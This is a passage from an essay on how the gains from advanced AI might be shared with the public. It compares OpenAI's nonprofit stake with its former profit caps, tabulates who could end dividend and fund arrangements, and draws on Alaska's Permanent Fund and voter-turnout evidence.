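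Whether humanity lost by this change depends on how much OpenAI earns. Suppose the caps had allowed investors to receive $1 trillion in total, ignoring the extra shares. If OpenAI earned $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure, but its 26% stake gives it $130 billion. If OpenAI earned $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $19 trillion under the old structure, but the stake gives it $5.2 trillion. The nonprofit gets the same amount either way if OpenAI earns about $1.35 trillion. So the foundation does better in an ordinary future but much worse in the one the caps were meant for, in which a single company receives a large part of the world's income.

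Even $130 billion is small when shared across a country. Invested at 4%, it would pay each American adult $19 a year, and OpenAI made its promise to all of humanity, not only Americans.

### Who would keep the arrangements in place

All of these arrangements face the objection that somebody has to keep them going, and that the people who benefit may lose the power to insist on it. The argument that governments look after people because they need their work applies to a dividend as much as to a school.

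| Arrangement | Who could end it | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital or AI | Any later government, or a country that leaves the agreement | Voters |
| Public fund | Legislators who want the money for something else | Voters, and a constitution if it protects the fund |
| Shares in people's own names | The holders, by selling, or a government that taxes or seizes them | Property law and courts |
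| Benefits tied to unemployment | Legislators | Voters |
| Unions and minimum wages | Employers who can replace workers, or legislators | Strikes and voters |
| A company's promise | Its directors, under pressure from investors | State officials who supervise charities |

Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power without being needed for production. The ability to destroy things can also give people power, and AI could spread that ability widely, for instance by making it easier to engineer viruses. Trammell and Patel don't recommend blackmail, but they think that with some imagination a society could keep enough power in ordinary people's hands for them to demand a say. They compare this to how people who stopped doing physical work could stay fit by going to the gym, without going back to that work. It is hard to see what the equivalent of the gym would be, because a threat strong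 enough to frighten a government with robot police would also endanger everyone else, and the government would have a strong reason to take away people's ability to make it.

Arrangements made early may last, because people who receive a payment come to expect it and vote to protect it, as pensioners do. The payment may also make them more likely to vote. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) found that when Alaska's dividend was 10% larger, turnout in elections for governor a month later was 1.4 percentage points higher, mainly because more young and poor people voted. Miller reports that the $1,000-a-month trial had no effect on political participation, but charities funded that trial, so recipients had no payment to defend at an election.

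Alaska's record supports this reply only in part. The fund's savings have survived for half a century, through several collapses in the price of oil. The constitution protects them, and changing it takes two thirds of both chambers and a majority of voters. An ordinary law sets the dividend formula, which the state followed for 34 years until a budget crisis. Even a popular payment that goes to nearly every voter can shrink to a third of its legal amount when its size depends on a yearly vote. OpenAI's cap had no large group of beneficiaries who knew what it was worth to them, and it lasted six years.

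Ordinary competition for money was enough to make both arrangements fail, even in places where people's work was still needed, so advanced AI can't be the reason. This makes the early reply more convincing in one way, because a rule that legislators can't easily change would have helped in Alaska. But such a rule still relies on courts and on officials who obey them.

Acting early also has practical advantages, because shares are cheaper before AI profits arrive and today's voters can still strike, quit and refuse to enforce orders if a government breaks its word. But they have to act before most of them have lost anything. Alaskans set up their fund after watching legislators spend $900 million, and Americans have so far had no comparable shock from AI.
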